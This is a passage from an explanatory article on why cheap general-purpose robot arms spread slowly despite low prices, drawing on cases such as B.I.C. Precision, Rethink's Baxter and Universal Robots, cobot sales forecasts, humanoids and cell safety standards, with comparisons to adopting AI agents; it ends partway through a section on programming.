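# Integration Costs and the Slow Adoption of Cheap Robots and AI Agents

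## What a low price leaves out

How fast automation spreads through an economy depends on what firms must spend to get useful work out of a machine, and the machine's price is only part of that. Since about 2010, several makers have sold low-priced factory robot arms that can do many different jobs, yet few firms own one. Forecasters now ask how quickly firms would adopt good, cheap AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. The answer depends partly on why so few firms adopted the robot arms.

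### One arm, two lathes

B.I.C. Precision Machine is a job shop, a small factory that makes parts to order, in Blanchester, Ohio. One of its repeat contracts was for the silicon iron cores in railroad safety devices. According to Modern Machine Shop's *Job Shop Automates Using Cobot Arm*, one employee at a time loaded and unloaded two lathes, more or less walking in circles all day because each cut was so short. The shop ran the job on two shifts and rotated employees through it a week at a time. Employees hated the job, and quality suffered with the rotation. So the shop bought a seven-jointed robot arm that could reach one metre and lift 11 pounds.

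The arm could not do the job as delivered. The cores start out as forgings and vary in shape, so the supplier, Absolute Machine Tools, designed an air-powered gripper to replace the electric one. The lathes stood at right angles, and the two firms had to set them parallel to fit the arm between them. The second lathe needed special stations where the arm could put one core down before picking up another. The shop then taught the arm ten positions with a tablet app that records its path. The arm can now work through up to 20 cores in about half an hour before an employee has to replace the finished ones with fresh ones. Sarah Burns, who manages the shop's business operations, thinks the project was worth it, but she told the magazine that the gripper and the programming took time, and that even "easy" automation of this kind had not worked at once.

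The *sticker price* is the advertised price of the machine or software alone. The *installed cost* is everything a firm pays, including the sticker price, to get the machine or software doing useful work. Most of the difference is the cost of *integration*, the work of fitting a robot or an AI agent to one firm's site, equipment, data and procedures. B.I.C.'s new gripper, moved lathes and ten taught positions were all part of integration. *Integrators* are firms that design, install and program robots for others. They deliver a *work cell*, which is the robot with its gripper, fixtures, sensors, safety equipment and controls, arranged for one job. Factories visited for *Manufacturing in America* (Berger, Sanneman and colleagues, 2020) reported that a robot's purchase price is only about a quarter of its installed cost.

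A work cell also needs a safety check. B.I.C. chose a type of arm that can work beside people without a fence, which mattered to the shop because it did not want the robot to replace anyone. But a safe arm does not guarantee a safe cell. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of the international safety standard for robot cells, classes the robot by itself as "partly completed machinery" and points out that hazards are often unique to each application. An arm that carries a hot metal bolt poses a different risk from one that carries a box of paper tissues. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because a firm can validate an application as collaborative but not an arm by itself.

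Fitting can go quickly. Control Design's *What collaborative robot integration looks like* (2017) includes a detailed account by Jeff Richlin, an integrator, of a successful job his company did for Lowercase, a small maker of eyeglass frames in Brooklyn, though he is describing a service he sells. The arm needed 3D-printed jaws, a table with fixtures for stacks of raw material, a valve to clamp each part, a sensor in case the air pressure failed, and a program that had the arm press the cutting machine's start button with one finger of its gripper. Richlin's company also does a safety audit on its projects. The code took about an hour to write, and the whole integration took a week. The job involved about as many tasks as B.I.C.'s, but the tasks had become cheaper.

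### What "general-purpose" means

A firm can buy a complete industrial robot, as the industry defines the term, without the tool or program it needs to do a job. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines an *industrial robot* as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator (a jointed mechanical arm) with three or more axes of motion, for use in industrial automation. The definition covers the arm, its controller and the means of programming it, but not the gripper or welding gun at the end of the arm. ISO counts that tool, along with the sensors and the program for the task, as part of a larger "robot system".

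A *collaborative robot*, or *cobot*, is a robot arm for work near people, usually lighter, slower and easier to program than other industrial robots. The arms at B.I.C. and Lowercase were cobots. IFR's *Industrial robots* lists their typical features as light materials, rounded contours, padding, and sensors that keep force and speed under set limits if the arm touches someone.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which compiles the industry's statistics, explains the two adjectives in ISO's definition of an industrial robot. "Reprogrammable" means that a user can change the robot's motions without physically altering it. "Multipurpose" means that a user can adapt it to a different application by physically altering it. A robot arm is general-purpose only in this sense. The same arm can load a lathe, weld a tube or stack boxes, but the firm has to pay someone to fit it to each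 job.

A more capable robot is not necessarily easier to integrate. In NIST's *Getting a Grip on What's Next for Robotics in Manufacturing*, Andrew Peterson, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that people can build and program a robot to do almost anything, but with every added function the program has to allow for more conditions in the robot's surroundings, which makes the robot harder to adapt to further tasks. Berger and colleagues, who visited 44 American manufacturers between 2018 and the start of the pandemic, found that the few firms with robots used them for the same operation. An Arizona company took almost seven years to work out which operation its robot could do well. When the researchers asked why, the answer was "Hubris," followed by "We thought we could get it to do more than it could."

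Before B.I.C. installed the arm, it could put a different employee on the lathes every week without designing a gripper for irregular forgings or turning the lathes round. A person who finds a part askew simply turns it. In *How to Make Your First Robot Integration a Success*, Minner warns small manufacturers that occasional inconsistencies in a process can upset an automation project, and advises them to involve the staff who do the work by hand, because they can see such trouble coming. Those workers have presumably been correcting the inconsistencies for years without anyone writing them down.

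Workers need some training too. Young machinists at one firm that Berger and colleagues visited learned to run its computer-controlled machine tools in an eight-week course. But their training carries over from one part to the next more than a robot's program and gripper usually do. Julie Shah, a roboticist at MIT, attributes the problem to who programs the robots. Robots "are designed to be programmed by people that understand robots", she says in Brown's *How smaller firms can harness the potential of collaborative robots*, and those people may not understand the work. Shah would like line workers to teach a robot a task much as they would teach a colleague. If that became normal, the cost of fitting a robot to each task would fall toward the cost of showing a new employee the job.

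An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with limited human direction. Researchers differ on how limited that direction must be. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) sets a strict test: the system receives a goal rather than a specified task, selects its own tools, tracks its progress between steps, and delivers finished work without human intervention. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most agents are not fully autonomous and includes a graded scale of autonomy. In the middle of that scale, the system does most tasks by itself but relies on its user for the critical decisions.

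An agent takes less work to fit into a firm than a robot arm but more than a new employee. A manager can give it a goal in ordinary language, as they would a colleague, and it can move from a spreadsheet to a contract without the new gripper a robot arm might need. But it can choose only among the tools it has been given, so someone has to connect it to the firm's files and systems, decide what it may change, and check the results. How much of this agents can do for themselves is probably the most important open question in the comparison with robots.

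### Owning a machine and using it

People who argue about whether a technology is spreading often use different measures. The *adoption rate* is the share of firms or plants that use it at all. *Intensity of use* is how much of an adopting firm's work the technology does.

Imagine two towns, each with 100 workshops of equal size. In Eastby, 90 workshops own a robot, but each robot does only 1% of its workshop's work. In Westby, 5 workshops own robots, and those robots do 60% of the work there. Eastby's adoption rate is 90% and Westby's is 5%. When firms are the same size, the share of all work that robots do is the adoption rate multiplied by the average intensity:

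- Eastby: 90% × 1% = 0.9%
- Westby: 5% × 60% = 3%

Someone who surveyed the owners would call Eastby the more automated town, and someone who counted the hours of work would pick Westby.

Real industries can look much like Westby. Berger and colleagues visited one Ohio car-parts supplier that ran 105 robots, while all the other small and mid-sized firms they saw in that state had together bought one robot in five years. In *World Robotics 2025*, the robot industry's statistical yearbook, Müller (2025) describes the share of companies that use robots as "still rather small". The yearbook also tracks the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, which has been rising. That number can rise when existing owners buy more robots, even if no new firm buys any.

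Adoption figures for AI agents can be even less precise. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* cites a survey of software developers whose headline figure combines those who use agents with those who only plan to. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, cautions in the same paper that adoption "should not be confused with maturity".

The two measures also depend on different costs. The sticker price and the first installation largely determine whether a firm adopts at all. After that, the firm must fit the machine to each further job, which holds down intensity even when the firm is pleased with the machine.

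### Price and the other costs

Cheap robot arms have been on sale for well over a decade and most firms still do without them, so price alone cannot explain the slow adoption. If the arm is a quarter of the installed cost, halving its price cuts the buyer's bill by only an eighth. Integration, scale, unreliability and the redesign of work are four other costs that could explain why more firms have not adopted the arms.

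Integration was the first cost B.I.C. met. A firm pays for most of its integration before the machine has made anything, so the cost per part depends on how many parts follow. The owner of a Tesla supplier told Berger and colleagues that he would have bought a robot if he had known four years earlier how much Tesla would order. He did not buy one because Tesla had made no long-term commitment. Many small manufacturers are in a harder position because they make many different parts in small batches.

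Unreliable automation costs money through *exceptions*, cases it cannot handle and a person must, such as when a forging slips out of a robot's gripper. The firm pays for the spoiled part and for someone to stay close enough to notice. Sometimes it must also pay to prove that the automation is reliable. One metalworking firm that Berger and colleagues visited already had certification for automated welding when it bought a welding robot for US Navy work, but getting the Navy to certify the robot's welds as reliable took four more years.

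*Workflow redesign* means changing who does what, and in what order, to suit a new technology. B.I.C. needed only a little, as its employees now set out parts for the arm and check tolerances. Larger firms can need more. A senior manager at a multinational told Berger and colleagues that customers wanted to begin with artificial intelligence before they had described or standardised their processes. He said a firm that links up its systems in that state gets "connected chaos".

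Sellers and users of cobots reply that these costs are shrinking, and Lowercase's week-long installation is evidence for them. Suraj Jandu, an engineer at the British manufacturer Pailton Engineering, writes in Machinery Market's *A smarter route to automation* (2026) that set-up, programming and integration costs had long made automation hard to justify for specialist producers. He says cobots change that calculation significantly but don't solve every part of the problem. In Begg's *What High-Mix, Low-Volume Automation Really Requires* (2026), Jerry Perez of the robot maker FANUC similarly says that cobots may lower the barriers, but the engineering decisions that determine whether an installation succeeds remain. Neither man has much reason to dwell on the difficulties, since Jandu's firm had just installed a cobot and Perez's makes them, yet both claim only that cobots reduce those difficulties.

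A simpler explanation is that a robot is not useful to most firms. Virtually all the factories that Berger and colleagues visited had bought other new equipment or software in the previous five years, including computer-controlled machine tools that a machinist can often set up for a new job in a few hours. Owners could evidently find money for machines that suited small, mixed orders, but robots did not suit those orders. This explanation is hard to separate from the four costs. Cheaper fitting would have made a robot useful to the several owners who said they wanted one but lacked a large enough order to justify it, though it would not help a shop whose work no robot arm can do well.

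Whether adoption is slow also depends on the comparison. Berger and colleagues were surprised to see so few robots because they had read forecasts, mostly from the 2010s, that machines would replace large numbers of workers within five to ten years. Those forecasters had based their predictions on what the technology could do. Robots certainly spread slowly compared with those forecasts, but the same record might look ordinary compared with the time earlier factory equipment took to spread, or with the number of firms that would have made money from a robot. The same applies to AI agents, which could fall well short of their makers' forecasts and still spread faster than any earlier office technology.

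## How low-priced general-purpose robots have sold

Cobots are the closest thing to a test of what happens when makers cut the price of a general-purpose robot. Two early makers stand out. Rethink Robotics of Boston sold a famous robot but closed after ten years. Universal Robots of Denmark sold a plainer arm and by 2018 claimed 60% of the cobot market. Their histories help distinguish the cost of fitting a cheap robot to a job from the limits of the robot itself.

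### Rethink Robotics and Baxter

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot company iRobot, started Rethink Robotics with Ann Whitaker in 2008. By June 2012 the company had raised $62 million but had not yet sold a robot, according to *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown* (Crowe, 2018). That September it launched Baxter, a two-armed robot with a list price of $22,000. The robotics website Hizook put the price of comparable arms at about $100,000 each, so Baxter cost about a ninth as much as a comparable pair.

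Rethink also promised to eliminate the cost of fitting the robot to a factory, saying that Baxter came "with zero integration required" (Owano 2012, *Your next assembly lines may have Baxter robot doing pick-up*). That saving would have been worth more to buyers than the low price. If the robot is a quarter of the installed cost, as American factories told Berger and colleagues, a $22,000 robot needs another $66,000 of work and equipment. The ratio may not hold for a robot this cheap, but even a much smaller integration bill could have exceeded the robot's price.

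Several of Baxter's features were meant to support the promise. Users taught it a job by demonstration, and it could work beside people without a cage. "You can hug Baxter," Brooks said in 2012, as Scientific American reported. The robot also carried five cameras, a ring of ultrasonic sensors in its head and force sensing at each joint, which a factory would otherwise have had to buy and connect.

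Much of that safety came from springs. In an ordinary robot joint, a motor turns the joint through a gearbox. All of these parts are rigid, so the arm can move fast and stop where the controller sends it. Rethink licensed a different design from MIT, the *series elastic actuator*, which puts a spring between the gearbox and the joint. If the arm bumps into someone, the spring gives. But the spring also gives when the arm lifts a part or stops suddenly, which leaves the hand slightly out of position. If the shoulder gives by a tenth of a degree, the hand of an arm with Baxter's reach, about 104 centimetres, is off by nearly 2 millimetres.

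Software can correct some of this error, but slowly and imperfectly. Ilian Bonev, a robotics professor and co-founder of Mecademic, told Crowe that a flexible arm is extremely difficult to control, especially when the user wants short cycles. He thought Rethink had probably put too much effort into fixing hardware problems with software. Mecademic makes robot arms, so Bonev is not neutral, but everyone Crowe spoke to named the springs as a major reason for the lack of precision. Rethink did not answer Crowe's questions about them.

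Factories care about *repeatability*, which is how closely an arm returns to the same point each time. The arm at B.I.C. works from ten taught positions, and a taught position is little use if the arm returns to a slightly different spot. Steve Leach, president of Numatic Engineering, a California integrator that began selling Baxter in 2013, told Crowe that potential customers kept raising repeatability and lost interest after watching a demonstration. Dan O'Brien, whose firm Gibson Engineering also sold Baxter, recalled that the noise of the robot's springs made customers think it was a poor mechanism.

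MIT News reported in August 2013 that Rethink had sold hundreds of Baxters. In September 2015, the company had only recently passed 1,000 robots, and universities had bought a good portion of them. Numatic sold none in its first twelve months.

The low price did attract universities. The day after the launch, Tobe (2012), in *Is Baxter the biggest story in robotics?*, guessed that research laboratories might be the first to buy Baxter because it was the cheapest two-armed system available. Rethink brought out a research version in 2013, also at $22,000, including a service plan. In RoboticsTomorrow's *Rethink Robotics Launches New Generation of Humanoid Robots* (2013), Brooks says that laboratories could now buy a working robot and program new applications for it themselves. Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist at Brown University, told Crowe that everyone in robotics research had either a Baxter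 or "a friend with a Baxter". At Berkeley, Ruzena Bajcsy used Baxters every week to teach a course of 150 students.

Factories pay for integration so that they can start making parts. In a laboratory, getting a robot to do a new task is often the research itself, and students supply much of the labour. A spring-loaded arm that drifts by a millimetre or two can also be a good thesis subject. Baxter's popularity with universities therefore does not show whether factories refused it because it was imprecise or because of the work needed to integrate it. Monroe Good, who held the rights to the last 100 Baxters, told Crowe he had never tried to sell one to a manufacturer, because he did not want a buyer calling later to complain.

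Rethink tried again in 2015 with Sawyer, which had one arm instead of two, was smaller and lighter, could lift more, and had better motion control and vision. Sellers told Crowe that Sawyer had many of the same problems. One said Rethink described features as finished, but when his firm tried them, they worked only in a narrow range of applications.

Investors put a total of $149.5 million into Rethink, including a final $18 million in August 2017. The first thousand robots at Baxter's list price would have brought in about $22 million, before manufacturing costs. Sales fell short of expectations, cash ran low, and a deal to sell the company collapsed at the last minute. Rethink closed on October 3, 2018. Three weeks later, the German automation group HAHN bought its intellectual property and went on selling Sawyer.

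### Universal Robots and the plainer arm

Universal Robots, founded in 2005, had sold more than 1,000 cobots by May 2013 and more than 8,000 by the end of 2015. It sold its 25,000th in September 2018. Teradyne, an American company, bought Universal Robots for $350 million in 2015.

On paper, Universal's arms were less advanced than Baxter. In Robohub's *What's the legacy of Rethink Robotics?* (2018), Bonev lists features that even the latest Universal arms lacked: built-in cameras, a seventh joint, torque sensors in the joints, spring-loaded actuators, and software to stop the robot hitting itself. Universal started with a fairly standard arm that was easy to manufacture, a simple programming interface and some basic safety functions. It then improved the arm gradually and, most importantly in Bonev's view, built up its network of distributors. He writes that Rethink tried to release untested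 technology all at once.

Numatic later offered Universal's arms too, and its sales are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. After selling no Rethink robots in a year, it sold one Universal arm in its first week with them and 18 in its first year. By late 2018 it was on course to sell more than 300. Because the same integrator offered both robots, its skill at fitting them to a factory is unlikely to explain the gap. But this is only one firm, and it tried the two robots at different times, so cobots may have become easier to sell in between. Leach also had a commercial interest in the brand he still sold.

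Universal's arms needed integration as well. One reader who commented under Crowe's article claimed they had been about to buy a Sawyer because Universal's arm needed too much support after the sale, which was "very costly and not perfect". An anonymous comment is thin evidence, but it suggests that factories did not choose Universal's arm to avoid integration work.

So integration alone cannot explain Baxter's failure. Rethink had tried harder than Universal to make a robot that came ready to work, but factories preferred Universal's arm, which could do the job once someone had set it up. Bruce Welty, the founder of the warehouse-robot company Locus Robotics, told Crowe that Baxter was "a roboticist's robot, not a tool for a job."

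A weak robot can also look like one that is expensive to integrate. An imprecise arm needs better fixtures, slower movements and more tuning to do a given job, and each of these adds to the cost of integration. Still, the comparison shows that a low price and easy programming were not enough to sell an arm that fell short of what factories needed.

Even Universal, the winner, sold few arms by industry standards. The 25,000 it had sold by September 2018 equaled about 1% of the industrial robots then in use worldwide.

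### A tenth of the market, against a forecast of a third

Industry bodies and analysts expected cobots to spread much faster than they did. In 2016 the IFR predicted that robots working beside people would have their "breakthrough" between 2017 and 2019, according to a Universal Robots press release (2016) welcoming the prediction. Robotics & Automation News' *Record sales of collaborative robots reveal increasing demand for end-of-arm tooling* reported from the IFR's yearbook that factories installed almost 14,000 cobots in 2018, 23% more than the year before. That was only about 3% of the industrial robots installed that year.

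By 2021 the share was about 6%. Asked whether cobots had a "killer app", Susanne Bieller, the IFR's general secretary, replied, "We're still finding niches and applications" (Robotics 24/7, *10 Industrial and Service Robotics Trends*). The 2017 and 2024 figures below come from Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs*, which summarizes IFR data, and the 2023 share comes from the IFR itself.

| Year | Cobots installed | Share of all industrial robots installed | Reported by |
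|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | just over 11,000 | 2.8% | Plastech |
| 2018 | almost 14,000 | about 3.4% | Robotics & Automation News; share worked out from Müller's totals |
| 2023 | over 57,000 | 10.5% | IFR; count from Plastech |
| 2024 | over 64,500 | nearly 12% | Plastech |

Annual cobot installations grew fast by most standards, rising almost sixfold in seven years, while installations of all industrial robots rose by a little over a third. Cobots accounted for about a third of that overall increase. But under the best-known forecast, they were to make up 34% of the market by 2025.

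Crowe repeated that figure in 2018 to reassure readers that Rethink's closure did not mean the market was slowing. Vision Systems Design's *Collaborative robots to boost Internet of Things market growth* (2019) attributes the figure to BI Intelligence, Business Insider's research service, and the wider spending forecast to the IFR and Loup Ventures, an investment firm. Neither Crowe nor Vision Systems Design makes clear whether the 34% refers to the number of robots or the money spent on them, which matters because cobots cost less than other robots.

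BI Intelligence's 34% was almost certainly a share of units. Loup Ventures' own forecast, as summarised by the trade magazine Refrigerated & Frozen Foods, put cobot sales at 8,950 in 2016. Factories installed about 297,000 industrial robots that year, so cobots were 3% of units, which matches BI Intelligence's starting point. For 2025, Loup Ventures expected cobots to bring in about $9 billion of a $33 billion market, or 27% of the value, which does not match the 34%.

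Measured in units, the forecast was far too high. The IFR's release on 2025 gives no cobot share, but 34% of the 603,000 industrial robots installed that year would have been about 205,000 cobots, more than three times the number in 2024. The market research firm Interact Analysis puts cobots at about 57,000 in 2025 and all industrial robots at about 550,000, according to Wiley Industry News' *Forecast* (2026). On those figures, cobots' share was about 10% if the larger figure includes them and about 9% if it doesn't.

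Loup Ventures' forecast was even further off in absolute terms. It expected 434,404 cobots to be sold in 2025, up from 3,675 in 2015, or growth of about 61% a year. Actual sales were roughly an eighth of that by Interact Analysis's count. Yet the firm was almost exactly right about the price. Its figures imply an average price of about $20,700 in 2025, and Interact Analysis's imply about $21,000.

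This result is hard to reconcile with the expectation that adoption follows price. Loup Ventures had reasoned that lower costs and greater flexibility would make cobots spread much faster than other robots. Costs fell to the level it expected, but buyers bought only an eighth as many robots as it forecast. The error may be partly that it assumed too much flexibility. It acknowledged that limits on weight and speed would restrict cobots to certain applications, but evidently underestimated the effect of those limits. The forecast of 61% annual growth was also extreme, and sales could fall far short of it and still do well.

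### What a cobot costs now

Interact Analysis estimates that makers shipped about 57,000 cobots in 2025 and earned a little over $1.2 billion from them, according to Robotics 24/7's *17.3% growth forecast for collaborative robot shipments from 2025-30* (2026). The average price of about $21,000 is close to the 2012 list price of Rethink's Baxter, which looked revolutionary at the time, and well below it after inflation.

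Average cobot prices differ widely between countries. China bought 54.7% of the cobots but accounted for only 35% of the revenue, or about $13,500 per cobot, compared with about $30,000 elsewhere. North American buyers ordered 7,212 cobots worth $241 million in 2025, or about $33,400 each, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026), which reports figures from A3, the North American automation association. The other robots they ordered averaged about $68,000. Cobots were 19.6% of the robots ordered but only 10.7% of the money spent, so it matters whether a forecast is in units or value.

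Interact Analysis's counts and the IFR's cannot be combined in one series. Interact Analysis's figures imply shipments of about 50,000 cobots in 2024, whereas the IFR counted more than 64,500 installed that year. The two may define cobots differently. Comparing the IFR's number for 2024 with Interact Analysis's number for 2025 would suggest that the market shrank by 12%, but Interact Analysis recorded growth of 14.5%.

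The line between cobots and traditional industrial robots is also becoming harder to draw. Cobots traditionally lifted 10 kilograms or less, but makers now sell much stronger ones. The Chinese firm JAKA already has a 40-kilogram model and is developing a 90-kilogram one. Interact Analysis calls these "industrial cobots" and says they are aimed at work that traditional industrial robots already do, such as handling car parts and metal. It attributes the growth in 2025 mainly to large equipment upgrades in electronics factories, a recovery in the semiconductor industry and more automation in warehouses, and adds that cobots also became safer, cheaper and easier to use. Some of the recent growth therefore probably comes from large users choosing cobots where they might once have bought another kind of arm, which raises the cobot share without bringing automation to new firms.

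Further price cuts will probably be modest. Average revenue per cobot in China fell by 7.9% in 2024 but by only 0.35% in 2025, as a price war eased. Interact Analysis expects shipments of 128,918 cobots and revenue of more than $2.3 billion in 2030, which implies an average price of about $17,800. That is about 15% lower than in 2025, but if the arm makes up a quarter of the installed cost, the total would fall by only about 4%.

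### Robots as a whole

Cobot sales have fallen short of forecasts, but industrial robots in general are selling well. Using IFR data, Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that factories installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11% from the year before and more than double the 254,000 installed in 2015. China accounted for 59% of the total, which exceeded the 575,000 that the IFR's Müller had forecast a year earlier.

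About 5 million industrial robots now work in factories, more than twice as many as seven years ago, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. It argues that easier programming and integration are reducing deployment costs and attracting new kinds of customers. The IFR represents robot makers among others, and its president, Jane Heffner, is also a vice-president at Teradyne Robotics, part of the company that bought Universal Robots. Because its counts are based on reports from suppliers and national associations, this commercial interest is more of a concern for its forecasts and explanations than for its totals.

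Robot sales to new kinds of customers do not always last. In China, robot installations in the food and beverage industry rose by 86% in 2024 and then fell by 37% in 2025, and those in textiles fell by 92%. According to Müller's yearbook, one reason such customers struggle is that they need engineering skills as well as the robot, and the integrators who could supply those skills are often the bottleneck.

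Cobots still make up about one in ten new industrial robots. The rest are more expensive and go largely to industries that have long used robots. Electronics and car makers together bought nearly half of those installed in 2024. Any explanation of why cheap robots have spread slowly must account for the many firms that readily buy expensive ones.

Robots built for a particular job outside the production line have also sold well. Makers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, which do commercial work such as cleaning and delivery, in 2025, 24% more than in 2024 (IFR, 2026). The largest group, about 117,000 robots, moved goods, and was about twice the number of cobots that Interact Analysis counted that year. These figures fit Welty's remark about Baxter. A robot that carries goods around a building does fewer jobs than an arm could in principle do, but the customer knows what it is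 for, and the maker can solve many of the integration problems once for all its customers.

### Humanoid robots

Several companies are now selling *humanoid robots*, which are meant to be even more general-purpose. These robots have bodies roughly like a person's, with a head, arms and usually legs. Part of the argument for this shape is that integration should require fewer changes to a factory, because its benches, doors and tools already suit human bodies. Rethink made a similar argument for a different machine.

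Buyers installed 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, more than four-fifths of them in China, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 1001rss' *China dominates global humanoid robot market with over 80% of installations*. That is about sixteen times as many robots as Rethink sold in its first three years on the market. Some went to logistics, manufacturing and car making, but the main uses were research and data collection, which largely means recording a robot's movements and sensor readings so that developers can train the AI that controls it. Most of these robots were therefore helping people develop better robots, as many Baxters did in university laboratories.

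Factory sales may still follow the early sales to researchers. Developers have to collect data before the robots can do useful work, and Counterpoint says mass production and commercialisation are speeding up. But Rethink's history suggests caution about treating research sales as a sign of factory demand, because its robot became a standard research tool but never became common in factories.

In 2026 the IFR predicted that humanoids would not see mass adoption as universal factory helpers, or in private homes, in the near or medium term. Its reason is performance, since factory tasks are repetitive and need millimetre precision at high speed, and conventional robots excel at them. It thinks humanoids are better suited to service work, where mobility and a human manner matter more. It also notes that China's plan for 2026 to 2030 expects humanoids to be commercialised towards the end of that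 period. Many of the federation's members make the conventional robots that humanoids would compete with, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing research, found that the motors, gears, batteries and sensors available for humanoids only partly meet industrial requirements for robustness, service life and cost. Flexible hands are the biggest bottleneck. The institute presents these gaps as an opportunity for engineering firms that could fill them. It also argues that hardware largely determines whether a humanoid is reliable and economical, even with recent advances in AI.

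If that is right, better AI will lower only part of the cost. A robot that can follow spoken instructions and navigate a workshop would save a firm much of the programming that B.I.C. had to do, but it would still need a hand that can hold an irregular forging thousands of times without dropping it or wearing out. Bonev thought Rethink had tried to make up for weak hardware with software, and today's humanoid makers have far better software than Rethink had. The consultancy Deloitte calls a factory floor full of capable humanoids a compelling vision for 2030 or 2040 but says the reality in 2026 is different.

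## What it takes to put a robot to work

After buying a robot arm, a firm must choose a job for it, build a work cell around it, check that the cell is safe, program the arm, connect it to other machines, test it, train people to run it and maintain it. These steps all depend on the building, the equipment and the parts, so a firm cannot simply copy what another factory did with the same arm.

### Choosing the job and laying out the cell

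The best first job for a robot is repetitive and varies little, and it helps if the job is unpleasant or dangerous for people. One Arizona manufacturer that Berger and colleagues visited bought a robot to plate parts with nickel. Because plating is a health hazard, the firm had always sent the parts to a subcontractor, which took 14 to 28 days to return them. The robot let the firm do the plating itself, at a distance from its employees.

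Only the firm can make this choice, because it depends on which orders will last and how much the parts differ. Another Arizona company makes force sensors in some 16,000 shapes and sizes. It uses robots for those that sell in volume, but for many of the others, employees assemble tiny parts by hand under magnification. A bad choice can set a firm back years. The company that took almost seven years to find one operation its robot did well had expected too much of it at first.

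Designing the cell means deciding how parts reach the robot, where they go next and who works nearby. In one German plant, a conveyor brings a 45-pound leaf blower to a robot. The robot lifts it, turns it around for a worker to inspect, and lowers it into a cardboard box that then moves to shipping. Another factory could buy the same arm but would have to work out its own conveyor, inspection post and boxes.

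The arm's position matters too. An arm too far from the conveyor cannot reach the box, and one too close may have to fold up awkwardly to pick up a part. According to *RobotGraffiti* (2024), a research paper from the University of Southern Denmark, finding the best position takes careful analysis of both the workplace and the task. A firm that relies on an expert for this needs the expert back every time the set-up changes.

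### Grippers, fixtures and sensors

A robot arm ends in a plate with bolt holes, and the firm has to choose or design a tool to attach there that suits the part's weight, shape and surface. A badly matched gripper drops or scratches parts, while a closely matched one may be useless for anything else. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) reports on interviews with robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Germany, France and Italy. One large robot maker said that gripping hardware was an enormous challenge. A multinational electronics manufacturer had solved part of the problem cheaply by 3D-printing grippers to fit its parts.

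Fixtures hold every part in the same place and at the same angle because a conventional robot program is essentially a list of positions, and the arm goes to them whether or not the part is there. If a bracket sits two millimetres too far to the left, a human welder will follow the joint without thinking, but a welding robot will lay its weld two millimetres to the right of it.

In Automation World's *Robotic Welding Cells* (2026), Matt Hendey, chief executive of the integrator THG Automation, advises buyers to ask whether their fixtures hold parts tightly enough for the robot to find the joint. He calls the arm the "most commoditized part of the cell" and says an arm on a table with a basic welding system is just an expensive sculpture. Hendey sells the rest of the cell, so he has a reason to stress its importance, but his point about fixtures seems sound.

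Changing the part can be cheaper than building a fixture for it. According to *Industrial Robot Integration*, a guide on an engineering firm's blog, adding a flat surface for the gripper or a bevelled edge that guides one piece into another can remove the need for a fixture. But this option is mostly open to firms that design their own products. A job shop that makes parts to a customer's drawing usually can't change their shape.

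The firm can also let the parts move and give the robot a sensor to find them. At thyssenkrupp's plant in Herrlisheim, in eastern France, two cobots drive screws into car engines that travel along an overhead conveyor and sometimes swing. A 3D camera tracks each engine, and the controller corrects the arm's path. The system handles six engine variants, and fewer than 1% of the screws fail inspection, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le prix du robot n'est qu'une part du coût complet d'une installation* (2026), an AI-written summary of a trade magazine's report. The published account gives no budget, so it is unclear whether the camera cost less than holding the engines still would have.

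Sanneman and her colleagues heard that even a change in lighting can affect what a robot perceives and stop production. An integrator who sets up a robot's camera in winter may have to come back to adjust it when sunlight reaches the workbench later in the year.

### Why a cobot without a cage needs a safety assessment

A safe robot arm can still be part of an unsafe cell, because the arm's maker does not know what it will hold or who will stand beside it. The risk also depends on how a firm installs, programs, uses and maintains the robot, according to ISO 10218-2, the current standard for robot cells (ISO, 2025).

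Suppose a robot arm stops as soon as it meets a force of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram bag. If it bumps someone with a flat padded surface of 10 square centimetres, the pressure is 10 newtons per square centimetre. If it is holding a screwdriver with a tip of a tenth of a square centimetre, the same force produces a pressure of 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, a hundred times as much, and the screwdriver could go through a hand.

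The danger of contact also depends on what surrounds the arm. A person can step back when a robot bumps them in open space, but not when the gripper pins their hand against a steel table. An annex to ISO's standard gives limits for both brief contact and contact that traps part of the body.

Manufacturing Dive lists four ways to protect people in a collaborative application:

- **Power and force limiting:** the robot moves gently enough that contact does no harm.
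- **Speed and separation monitoring:** sensors slow or stop the robot as someone approaches.
- **Monitored stop:** the robot stands still while a person is in its space.
- **Hand guiding:** a person leads the arm by hand.

Safety measures cost money, time or both. "Collaborative robotics is slow-motion robotics," a large maker of consumer products told Sanneman and colleagues. Some of the companies they interviewed preferred cages because caged robots can run faster and people can't interrupt them. A firm that leaves its safety assessment until late in the project may find that it has no room for the fence it needs, or that the robot must run so slowly that it saves too little.

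Firms that put a robot cell together themselves take on the integrator's work. ISO's rules for cells still apply to them, including the requirement for a user manual. *Warning! Explicit Content*, a Machine Design article by an author from Teradyne, which owns Universal Robots, warns that many of these buyers think they are exempt.

Robot makers can do some of the testing. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the companion standard for the arm now includes a method for measuring the maximum force of one class of robot. But they can't test a gripper the customer hasn't designed yet. And if the customer later changes the gripper or starts handling a heavier part, it has to reconsider the risks.

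### From the program to the first good part

Cobots have simplified programming more than any other step, but a technician who can program one make of robot may have to learn a new language for another. One robot manufacturer told Sanneman and her colleagues that the industry uses 17 to 20 programming languages, most of them proprietary. Teaching the arm its positions is quick, but the program also has to cover what the arm should do if a part is missing or the gripper closes on nothing. These cases take longer to find because some only turn up in production.

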